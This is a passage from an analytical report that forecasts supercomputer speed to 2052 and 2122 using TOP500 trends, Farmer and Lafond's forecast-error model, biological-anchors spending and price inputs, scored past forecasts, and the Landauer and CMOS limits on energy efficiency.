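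The same growth came from increases in both power and efficiency. Power doubled each year, and performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34. (These multiply to 2.7 instead of 2.5 because each comes from a separate fit.) Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of the growth came from using more electricity. The share is the same for the largest single site, where capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 and power by 2.3, which leaves 1.43 for efficiency.

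Power use can't keep growing at this rate. If the largest site kept doubling its power every ten months from 1,037 megawatts, it would need 19 terawatts by about 2038, roughly as much as humanity now uses. Spending would also become implausibly large. If the successors to a $7 billion machine cost 1.9 times as much each year, by 2040 one would cost about as much as the world's present annual output. The builders' budgets show strain much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

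Efficiency could go on improving for longer. Suppose the leading machine reaches 2 × 10^22 FLOPS and 9 gigawatts in 2030, as projected, and its power then stays fixed while efficiency keeps rising by a factor of 1.34 a year. By 2052 it would be about 600 times faster, at about 10^25 16-bit FLOPS. Dividing by 24.4, the ratio between SoftBank's mixed-precision and Linpack scores, gives about 5 × 10^23 on Linpack, or about half of yottascale. This machine would be far larger than any that governments have built for science.

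It is uncertain whether efficiency can keep rising at that rate for another quarter of a century. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, is the observation that computations per joule double about every eighteen months, a factor of 1.59 a year. Supercomputers have fallen far behind it. Benhari and colleagues report that the best efficiency on the Green500, the TOP500's companion ranking by energy use, rose from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, a factor of about 1.31 a year. By June 2026 it had reached only 73.3 billion, according to TOP500, whereas growth at the rate of Koomey's law since 2013 would have brought it to about 1,500 billion.

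The fastest machine on the list is no more efficient than the fastest in 2023. Frontier, the leader that year, performed 1.194 exaflops on 22.7 megawatts, or 52.6 billion operations per joule. LineShine, the current leader, performs 52.1 billion per joule, so it is faster only because it uses more power. El Capitan performs 60.9 billion per joule, so LineShine's domestic Chinese processors are part of the reason efficiency has not improved. Another may be that chip designers now concentrate on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, in which case 16-bit efficiency could keep rising while Linpack efficiency stays nearly flat.

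### How much the choice of series matters

The next table extends each trend from 2026 to 2052. The Linpack rows start from LineShine's score, and the AI rows start from 10^21 16-bit FLOPS, the capacity of a site with a million H100-equivalents.

| Series | Annual growth factor | FLOPS in 2052 |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack record, 2022–2026 | 1.19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| Linpack record, 2013–2026 | 1.38 | 9 × 10^21 |
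| Linpack record, 1993–2026 | 1.66 | 1 × 10^24 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Largest AI site, 2024–2026 | 3.3 | 3 × 10^34 |

The results differ by fourteen orders of magnitude, and converting the AI rows to something like Linpack would remove only 1.4 of them. The AI rows are only arithmetic, because they extend the growth in power long after it must have stopped. They still show that a fast trend over a few years is a poor guide to the next twenty-six.

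ENIAC, the leading machine of 1945, did about 5,000 additions a second. From ENIAC to LineShine, speed grew by an average factor of 1.52 a year, almost exactly the Pros' 1.53. The comparison is rough because the early figures are nominal instruction rates, but even a tenfold error would change the average by less than 0.05. The growth factor was about 1.43 a year from 1945 to 1993 and 1.87 over the next twenty years. On this longer record, the 1990s and 2000s were the exception, and growth since 2013 has been a little below the rate of the first half-century.

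The economist William Nordhaus went back further, covering two centuries of computing in a 2007 study. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that his study and a later one indicate growth faster than exponential, meaning that the yearly rate itself rises over time. Farmer and Lafond infer that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over about fifty years or less, which covers a forecast for 2052 but not one for 2122. But the Linpack record since 2013 counts against assuming that the acceleration will resume.

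### The error in a trend forecast

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such extrapolations usually are. They model progress as a random walk with drift. For the Linpack record, each year's change can be written as

log speed this year = log speed last year + μ + noise

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly gain, and the noise is a random amount with standard deviation σ. With logarithms to base 10, both are in orders of magnitude per year. In the more familiar method, which fits a straight line through the data, a good or bad year has no lasting effect and the next year returns to the line. In a random walk, each surprise shifts the starting point for every later year.

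A forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. Two errors result. The surprises of the next τ years add up, contributing a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with variance σ²/m, and multiplying the rate by τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The total is

variance of the error ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Future surprises cause most of the error in a forecast that covers fewer years than the record, but in a longer forecast most of the error comes from not knowing the true growth rate.

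The Linpack record has 33 yearly changes from 1993 to 2026. Their average is 0.22 orders of magnitude, the factor of 1.66 again, and their standard deviation happens to be 0.22 as well. The standard error of a forecast made now is therefore

2052: 0.22 × √(26 + 26²/33) = 0.22 × 6.8 = 1.5 orders of magnitude

2122: 0.22 × √(96 + 96²/33) = 0.22 × 19.4 = 4.3 orders of magnitude

For 2122, about three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. A 95% range runs from about 10^21 to 10^27 FLOPS in 2052 and from 10^31 to 10^48 in 2122, using the Student t distribution that Farmer and Lafond recommend when σ is estimated. The next table gives the middle half of the distribution, for comparison with the Pros' quartiles. Its second row uses only the thirteen changes since 2013, for which μ is 0.14 and σ is 0.18.

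| Data used | Median, 2052 | Quartiles, 2052 | Median, 2122 | Quartiles, 2122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2026 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 to 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^36 to 2 × 10^42 |
| 2013–2026 | 9 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^20 to 1 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^35 |

The chance of a yottascale machine by 2052 is about 51% based on the longer record and 11% based on the shorter one. Both are well below the 75% that one Pro gave. The chances of a machine with 10^42 FLOPS or more in 2122 are about 27% and 3%, respectively.

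The forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether growth really changed in 2013. The average rates before and after that year differ by about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance, particularly as analysts chose the date after seeing the data. The four slow years since 2022 are weak evidence on their own, because they are only about one standard deviation below what growth of 1.53 a year would have produced. Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, the longest window they reported, which favours using the full record. But the shorter record deserves some weight, because there is a physical explanation for the slowdown and the whole list slowed along with its leader.

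A forecaster who is unsure which record to trust should give a range that covers both rows, which for 2122 is roughly 10^28 to 10^42. The Pro who worked from growth rates gave nearly the same range, with quartiles of 3 × 10^29 and 10^42. That width seems about right for a forecast based on the Linpack record, and a narrower range would need other evidence.

### How well the method has been tested

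Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, including milk and memory chips, from past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for horizons of up to twenty years, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but their variance was about twice what a plain random walk allows. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that an unexpected change in one year tends to carry over into the next.

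The same adjustment would widen the ranges for supercomputers by more than a third, but it may not be needed. In the Linpack record, changes in successive years have a correlation of about −0.3, because a machine often holds the record for a year or two until a much faster one replaces it.

The test may also overstate how reliable the method is for this question. Its sample excludes 13 of the original 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement over the whole period. One of them was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Among the remaining 53, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, and there is some statistical evidence of a real bias beyond eleven years. The sample included no supercomputers. The nearest comparison is the cost of a transistor, which improved at almost the same rate as the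 Linpack record but with half the noise. A horizon of 96 years is nearly five times the longest one tested.

A more elaborate trend model would probably not help much. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tested Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units ever produced rather than to time. Wright's law did only slightly better than the time-based trend, and in most cases the two methods missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

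The formula also leaves out anything that has not yet affected the data. It has no upper limit, so the range for 2122 rises to 10^48 FLOPS whether or not enough energy exists to run such a machine. The drift includes the growth in power and spending that helped produce the past rate, as though that growth could continue indefinitely. The distribution does not account for a war or collapse that ended chip-making, since nothing like that has happened since 1993, or for a sudden gain from AI-designed hardware.

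## Other long-range forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

The speed of the world's fastest computer depends on the cost of each operation and how much a buyer will spend. Trend forecasts combine these two factors. Other forecasters have predicted them separately, as far ahead as 2050 or 2100, though mostly for AI rather than scientific supercomputers.

### Price and spending to 2050

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks argued in teams and revised their estimates. The two questions about computing hardware asked for the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor and the cost of computing for the largest AI experiment, each for 2024, 2030 and 2050. About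 30 superforecasters and at most 21 experts, few of whom specialised in AI, answered each question.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the prices into floating-point operations (FLOP) per dollar. The superforecasters' median for 2024 is 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and their later answers imply that the price of an operation halves every 4.1 years. They put the cost of the largest AI experiment of 2024 at $35 million and expected it to double only every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million in 2050.

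The experts' median for 2024 was $60 million. In a companion piece, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar derives yearly spending growth of 5.7% to 19.5% from the experts' low and high answers, compared with 6.4% to 11% for the superforecasters. At the experts' two rates, $60 million would grow to between about $250 million and $6 billion by 2050. The experts' forecasts were much higher at first, but they lowered them during the discussions.

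In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the same two quantities for a model of when somebody could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. (The model is called "biological anchors" because it uses brains and evolution to estimate how much computing such a system would require.) Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and that this amount would double every 2.5 years and eventually level off at 10^24 FLOP. She assumed that spending on the largest training run, the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, would be $1 billion in 2025. It would also double every 2.5 years at first, but never exceed 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which would grow by 3% a year.

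In 2022 Cotra raised the starting figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar because newer chips were two to three times better value than the one she had used, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and programs used more of the chips' capacity.

The largest training run is then

FLOP in the run = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The spending cap affects Cotra's figures by 2050, when 1% of the American economy would be about $500 billion if the economy grew by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. The last row of the table uses Hadshar's own guesses, from *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. Hadshar guesses that the price halves every 2.6 years, and that the bill starts at $650 million in 2025 and doubles every three years.

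| Inputs | FLOP per dollar in 2050 | Largest bill in 2050 | Largest training run in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 6 × 10^19 | $300 million | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10^20 | $500 billion | 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Cotra, with the 2022 price | 4 × 10^21 | $500 billion | 2 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Hadshar's own guesses | 5 × 10^21 | $210 billion | 1 × 10^33 FLOP |

The first two rows are four orders of magnitude apart, and spending accounts for more than three of them.

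These are totals for a whole run, so comparing them with supercomputers requires assuming a running time. One tournament team noted a general view that experiments longer than a few months are unwise. Over 100 days, the superforecasters' run would need a machine that sustains 2 × 10^21 FLOPS, and Cotra's original one would need 2 × 10^25. Allowing for the lower precision by dividing by 24.4, as before, gives roughly 10^20 and 10^24 on Linpack. The Linpack record would reach about the first speed in 2052 if it grew at its rate since 2022, and about the second if it grew at its rate since 1993, so separating price from spending has not narrowed the range.

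The growth rates also match. Before the cap, Cotra's two rates multiply to a factor of 1.74 a year, and the superforecasters' to 1.29. The Metaculus Pro who worked from growth rates used nearly the same figures, 1.74 and 1.3, as upper and lower quartiles.

The levelling off in Cotra's forecast has little effect by 2050 but a large one by 2122. If the price of computation kept halving every 2.5 years, it would reach her limit of 10^24 FLOP per dollar in the 2070s. After that, the largest run could grow only as fast as the economy. Extended to 2122, past the end of her model, these inputs give a run of about 4 × 10^36 FLOP and a Linpack speed of about 2 × 10^28 FLOPS. That speed is below the Pro's lower quartile for 2122 and fourteen orders of magnitude below the other Pro's 10^42. Cotra didn't have a firm basis for the limit. She called the hardware forecasts the estimates in her report most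 likely to be "knowably mistaken" and found them plausible only to about 2040.

Metaculus has also asked about training runs directly. *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) asks about the largest run by each of several dates. It stays open until January 2123 and had 93 forecasters. For one of its early dates, the median is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the quartiles are less than a factor of three apart. Forecasts further out vary much more. Another Metaculus question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, asks how large training runs will get before world output first grows by more than 30% in a year, which has no fixed date. The estimate is 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, with a range from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39.

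### Why the spending forecasts differed, and who was closer

Most superforecasters multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest amount. Some thought training costs had stayed near $10 million for years. They also argued that technology companies were cutting budgets, that language models were running out of text to learn from, and that savings from cheaper chips would cover the cost of larger models. One team wondered whether researchers had been spending to show off and would soon stop.

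Cotra started from what a company could raise. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash, were worth about ten times that, and might borrow 10% to 50% of their value for an attractive enough project. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions on one project by 2040, with perhaps $100 billion of it going to the final training run. She set the 1% cap by comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which cost about 1.7% and 3.6% of one year's output, each spread over several years.

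The early results favour Cotra. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022, which was already more than the median that superforecasters gave that year for 2024. Metaculus' question *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years* resolved at $178 million for its first date, apparently 2023, well above the $100 million that the median superforecaster expected for 2030. One reader of Hadshar's piece was baffled by the low numbers and pointed out that Microsoft had put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. Another replied that the forecasts dated from the summer before ChatGPT and were "still low, but not ridiculous".

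By 2023 the best chips offered 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 and well outside their 90% interval. The superforecasters were too pessimistic because many had used an old Wikipedia table that left out Nvidia's dedicated AI hardware, and so predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying. On one team, five of the eight forecasters had relied on faulty data. Cotra's original starting price was too high by even more, but her 2022 correction brought it close to the actual price.

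*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's growth rates with data for 2020–2025. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but much too low on algorithmic progress, which doesn't affect the size of the machine. But five years of data are limited support for a forecast to 2050. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that halving the price every 2.5 years for half a century is too optimistic, and that using a single value for each input hides how uncertain the result is. Spending can't stay on trend for long either, because Pilz and colleagues' projection of a $200 billion machine in 2030 is already within a factor of three of the ceiling that Cotra's inputs allow for 2050.

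The superforecasters' spending path deserves almost no weight in a forecast for 2052. The slower price decline they predicted is still possible, because their error was in the starting point and their predictions for the next twenty years can't be tested yet.

### When the first zettascale machine will arrive

Forecasters on Metaculus have estimated when computing will reach 10^21 FLOPS, or zettascale. The crowd's estimate in *When will the first zetta-FLOPS performer appear?* (2021) is April 2034. A similar question, on when zettascale computing will be achieved, has a median more than two years later, in November 2036, with a range from April 2033 to January 2041. Each question drew 30 forecasters.

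In 2018, Xiangke Liao and colleagues, supercomputer designers at China's National University of Defense Technology, projected a zettascale machine by 2035. In 2021, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, aimed for 2027. The table shows how much Linpack performance must grow to meet each date, starting from LineShine's score in June 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Annual growth factor needed |
|---|---|---|
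| Metaculus, first zetta-FLOPS performer | April 2034 | 2.2 |
| Liao and colleagues | End of 2035 | 1.9 |
| Metaculus, zettascale computing, median | November 2036 | 1.8 |
| The same question, upper end of range | January 2041 | 1.5 |

If the record kept growing at its average rate since 2013, a factor of 1.38 a year, it would reach zettascale around 2045. At the slower rate since 2022, it would take until about 2061. All of these dates are therefore too early unless growth speeds up considerably, and Gelsinger's date is out of reach on Linpack. Measured by theoretical peak at 16-bit precision, however, the largest AI campuses have already reached 10^21 operations per second.

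Liao and colleagues projected a machine that would draw 100 megawatts and perform 10^13 operations per joule, and the efficiency target is the part in doubt. LineShine performs 5.2 × 10^10 operations per joule, about 190 times fewer, so efficiency would have to improve by a factor of 1.8 each year to reach the target by 2035. If it improves by a factor of 1.31 each year, as it did on the Green500 list in the decade to 2023, a zettascale machine in 2035 would draw about 1.7 gigawatts. That is less than twice the power of the largest AI campus today, so the date is still conceivable if an owner is willing to run a machine of that size on 64-bit science, though nobody has announced one.

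Thomas Sterling, who helped invent the practice of building supercomputers from ordinary PCs, thought in 2012 that nobody would ever reach zettaflops with conventional floating-point hardware. He reasoned that signals can't travel faster than light, components can't be smaller than atoms, and thermal noise sets a minimum energy for a switch. The record was then about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOPS, nearly five orders of magnitude below zettascale. It has risen by a little over two orders of magnitude in the fourteen years since, so Sterling's claim is still open for 64-bit arithmetic. Low-precision machines have weakened it, because they are subject to the same three limits. A 64-bit operation uses more energy and circuitry than a 16-bit one, but larger sites can make up the difference.

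### Forecasts that time has tested

In 2008 the fastest computer ran at about one petaflops. The American military research agency DARPA wanted to know whether a machine a thousand times faster was possible by 2015 on 20 megawatts, and Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led a study of the question. His group extrapolated from the components of the day and found four obstacles. Energy was the worst, and the others were memory, coordinating vast numbers of simultaneous operations, and frequent hardware failures. Even the group's most aggressive design needed about 68 megawatts. Kogge concluded that the machine DARPA wanted would not exist by 2015, and in 2011 he doubted that it would exist in the foreseeable future.

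The claim about 2015 was correct, as the fastest machine that year had a score of 0.034 exaflops. In 2022 Frontier passed an exaflops on 21 megawatts, almost exactly the power budget that had seemed unachievable. It used about three and a half times less energy per operation than the 2008 design, an improvement of only 20% a year between 2015 and 2022. Kogge's engineering analysis was sound for 2015, but the more general pessimism of 2011 was proved wrong about a decade later. Extending the simple trend would also have been fairly accurate, since growth at the average rate from 1993 to 2008 would have produced an exascale machine in about 2019 or 2020.

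János Végh, a Hungarian computer scientist, made a stronger claim between 2017 and 2020. He concluded from TOP500 data that Linpack scores would level off near 0.35 exaflops however many processors builders added, because some of the work of running a program can't be divided among them. The record was below 0.15 exaflops when he first made the argument. Fugaku passed his limit in June 2020 with a score of 0.416 exaflops. Frontier reached three times the limit two years later, and LineShine's score is six times the limit.

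Végh had measured the unshared part on existing machines and treated it as nearly fixed, but designers were reducing it and making each processor do more. His argument has been more accurate for programs that communicate more than Linpack does. On the HPCG test, LineShine reaches 0.022 exaflops, far below 0.35 exaflops. A saturation argument can therefore be informative about much of the science that people do on these machines even if it is wrong about the official record.

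The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known optimistic forecasts. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He predicted that a supercomputer would match that by about 2010, and a $1,000 computer by 2019. He argued that each generation of technology speeds up the development of the next, so the growth rate keeps rising.

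The fastest supercomputer passed 2 × 10^16 FLOPS in 2013, three years late. The $1,000 forecast was further off. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy about 10^12 calculations a second in 2009, and graphics cards reached that early. His 2019 figure then required growth by a factor of 2.7 a year. A graphics card costing about $1,000 in 2019 performed around 10^13 32-bit operations a second, or around 10^14 at low precision. Even at low precision, it fell short of the forecast by a factor of more than a hundred. The supercomputer forecast held up better partly because governments could spend more on each machine, whereas the other forecast assumed a fixed $1,000.

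Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Végh, and the superforecasters who expected training costs to stay at $10 million, each treated a real feature of the machines of their time as a lasting limit, and that limit was passed within about three years. Kurzweil, DARPA and Gelsinger, on the optimistic side, were right about the direction but set their dates too early. Optimists go most badly wrong when their forecasts require growth to speed up, as Kurzweil's did for 2019. The forecast of the Pro who gives yottascale by 2052 a 75% chance also requires this. Both sceptics and optimists have also misjudged which machines would get the money, since the Pros expected the AI race to raise the Linpack record and the superforecasters hardly expected an AI race.

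For 2052, the record of earlier forecasts is a reason to discount any claim that a particular engineering obstacle will stop growth for good, and to add several years to any announced target. It is weaker evidence about physical limits, because no forecast tested so far has come close to one.

### How well anyone forecasts beyond ten years

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the general evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found that very little of it can support a conclusion. Most old forecasts are too vague to score. Few come with probabilities, so readers can't tell whether a forecaster who was wrong had been confident. There is usually no simple rival method to compare them with, so it is unclear whether a correct forecast was difficult or obvious. Forecasters also often had little reason to care about accuracy. The Metaculus questions have definite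 wording, probabilities and a trend to compare against, but they still give forecasters little reason to care about accuracy.

Few collections of long-range forecasts have been scored. In 2002 Richard Albright assessed one, a list of a hundred innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had thought very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the higher rate to steady trends in the underlying components. Those trends lasted for the whole of Kahn and Wiener's period, but growth in the Linpack record has been slowing since 2013.

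In 2023, Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, and his colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Forecasters can therefore have some skill 25 years ahead on subjects that change slowly. But computing speed changes quickly, and 25 years is only a quarter of the time to 2122.

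The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on four AI measures an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. But participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Raising all the technology forecasts to correct for the underestimate in AI would have made the carbon capture error worse.

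Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably better, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules, so the result may not fully apply to computing. It is still a reason to keep a forecast for 2052 close to the extrapolated range unless specific evidence supports leaving it.

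A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations near zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. This matters for the low end of the 2122 forecast because the chance of losing supercomputers altogether depends on such risks.

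## The least energy a calculation can use

Electricity use can't keep doubling, so in the long run, raising the record for computing speed depends on getting more operations from each joule. Physics limits how many operations a joule can power. Some limits apply only to the present kind of chip, others to any device that erases information, and a few to all matter.

### Where present machines stand

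KAIROS, a small 46-kilowatt machine at the University of Toulouse, led the Green500 in June 2026 with 73.28 billion Linpack operations per joule (TOP500, 2026), or about 14 trillionths of a joule per 64-bit operation. The German machine JEDI, which led in November 2024, achieved 72.73 billion (TOP500, 2025), so the record rose by less than 1% in nineteen months. JEDI and the top three machines in June 2026 all use the same Nvidia chip. TOP500 attributes the order of those three to size, because smaller installations of the same technology are slightly more efficient.

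According to Cozma (2026) in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, each LineShine processor has a theoretical speed of 60.3 teraflops and uses 690 watts, which works out to 87 billion operations per joule. The whole machine achieves 52 billion on Linpack. Its 45,360 processors would draw about 31 of its 42.2 megawatts, and the rest goes to the equipment around them. The machine also reaches only four fifths of its theoretical speed on Linpack. Eliminating both losses would raise efficiency by a factor of only 1.7, so any larger gain has to come from the chips.

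### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. The least possible amount can be worked out from a simple model of one bit, a box divided in half by a thin wall, with a single gas molecule inside. The bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before.

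First, someone pulls out the wall, and the molecule wanders through the whole volume V. Then a piston moves in slowly from the right until the molecule has only the left half. One molecule at temperature T exerts an average pressure of kT divided by the volume, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

work = kT × ln(V ÷ (V/2)) = kT ln 2

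Finally, the wall goes back in. The temperature is the same as at the start, so the molecule has gained no energy, and all the work has left the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the amount is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

No method of erasing a bit can release less heat than this on average. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon tested this limit with a microscopic glass bead that a laser held in one of two positions. As they erased the bead's position more slowly, the average heat released approached kT ln 2.

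A colder computer has a lower limit, but on Earth the energy used for refrigeration cancels the saving. Pumping heat from a chip at 3 kelvin to surroundings at 300 kelvin takes at least 99 times as much energy as the heat removed, so the total is no lower than the limit at room temperature. Only a computer in naturally cold surroundings, such as deep space, could benefit.

One joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. KAIROS uses enough energy on one 64-bit operation to erase 4.8 billion bits at that limit. This doesn't mean it could become 4.8 billion times more efficient, because each operation erases many bits.

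The erasing happens in the logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information about them. A 64-bit number uses 53 bits for its significant digits. Multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 AND gates, followed by nearly as many adders with two output bits each. The circuit produces more than 8,000 intermediate bits to get one answer, and the next multiplication overwrites them.

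Real chips also need circuitry to direct the arithmetic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) allows for a hundredfold range in the number of transistors that must switch for each operation. Applying the same range gives the last row of the table.

| What the machine erases for each 64-bit operation | Bits | Operations per joule at the limit | Gain over KAIROS |
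|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous answer | 64 | 5 × 10^18 | 74 million |
| All the multiplier's intermediate bits | 8,000 | 4 × 10^16 | 600,000 |
| A hundred times as many, for control and other overhead | 800,000 | 4 × 10^14 | 6,000 |

The first row would require a design that recovers its intermediate bits without erasing them. For conventional designs, the Landauer limit allows an energy-efficiency gain of a factor of between 6,000 and 600,000.

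### What holds conventional chips above the limit

Reliability alone raises the energy needed to about two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. Heat can flip a bit at random, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. With a barrier of only kT ln 2, the probability is one half and the bit is useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors that can each switch 1.83 billion times a second, which makes about 5 × 10^27 opportunities for error a year. Limiting the expected errors to one a year requires a barrier of about 64kT, some 90 times the Landauer limit.

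The wires use much more energy. A wire stores charge when its voltage rises, and an ordinary chip turns the stored energy into heat when the voltage falls. Each cycle of charging and discharging uses CV², where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt). Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches. At today's 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that length uses about 8,000 times the Landauer limit.

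Shrinking the transistors shortens the wires between them but hardly changes the wires' capacitance per unit length, which has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals down. A better insulator between the wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most, and the materials that come closest to that limit tend to be too brittle for chip factories. Spacing the wires further apart also reduces capacitance, but then signals have further to travel.

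Sending data over long wires uses the most energy. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), sending one bit across a chip takes 600, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. A program that fetches new data for every operation therefore uses nearly all its energy to move data, so more efficient arithmetic saves little.

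Halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter, but the savings are limited because a transistor never switches off completely. At room temperature, its current falls at most tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in the voltage that controls it. A transistor can in theory still work at 36 millivolts, but its "on" current is then only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting mistakes would probably use up the savings. Circuits also slow down at low voltage, so current leaks for longer during each operation. One analysis of a multiplier found that the best compromise was about 0.2 volts, but other researchers think practical chips need 0.5.

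Leakage once looked likely to become the largest part of a chip's energy use. With an older type of transistor, a chip the size of an H100 would leak 520 watts, most of the 700 watts an H100 is designed to draw. Fin-shaped transistors, which spread through the industry in the 2010s, reduce the leakage to about a hundredth of a watt. Leakage now matters mainly because it stops designers from lowering the voltage further.

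### The limit for present transistor technology

Ho and colleagues combined these costs to estimate how efficient CMOS chips can become. (CMOS, complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor, is the technology in nearly all processors.) They chose 4-bit arithmetic, the least demanding kind in practical use, and left out leakage as too small to matter. Their formula for the energy of one operation is

energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × V²)

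They gave each quantity a range from very optimistic to barely better than today.

| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, with one wire for each | 30 | 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
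| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times, treating every order of magnitude within a range as equally likely and allowing for unknown correlations between the quantities. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of its precision, so they divided by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which leaves room for a gain of about 207-fold, with a range of 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

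Recalculation supports the central figure. Putting the middle of each range into the formula gives 9 × 10^15, about twice the published result, but random draws should produce a lower figure because the larger of the two energy requirements in each draw dominates the total. The paper contains two small errors that don't affect the conclusion. It gives 1.3 × 10^18 operations per joule as the best case for wires, where the ranges imply 1.3 × 10^19, and it gives 4 × 10^-21 joules for kT ln 2, which is the value of kT alone.

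The conversion between precisions matters more. Halving the precision has roughly doubled a chip's speed, whereas the square rule predicts a fourfold gain. By Nvidia's specifications, its B200 chip of 2024 performs 2.25 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, or 9 × 10^12 4-bit operations. Efficiency could rise about 130-fold from the first figure before reaching the central limit, and about 520-fold from the second. The estimate of a 207-fold gain could easily be several times too low for chips that specialise in very low precision.

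Progress since 2023 has closed little of the gap to the limit. The B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, and the best Linpack efficiency has risen by only 12% since November 2023. The square rule gives a limit of about 1.8 × 10^13 operations per joule for 64-bit arithmetic, 250 times the efficiency of KAIROS. The zettascale machine that Liao and colleagues projected for 2035 would need 10^13 operations per joule across the entire machine, more than half of that limit.

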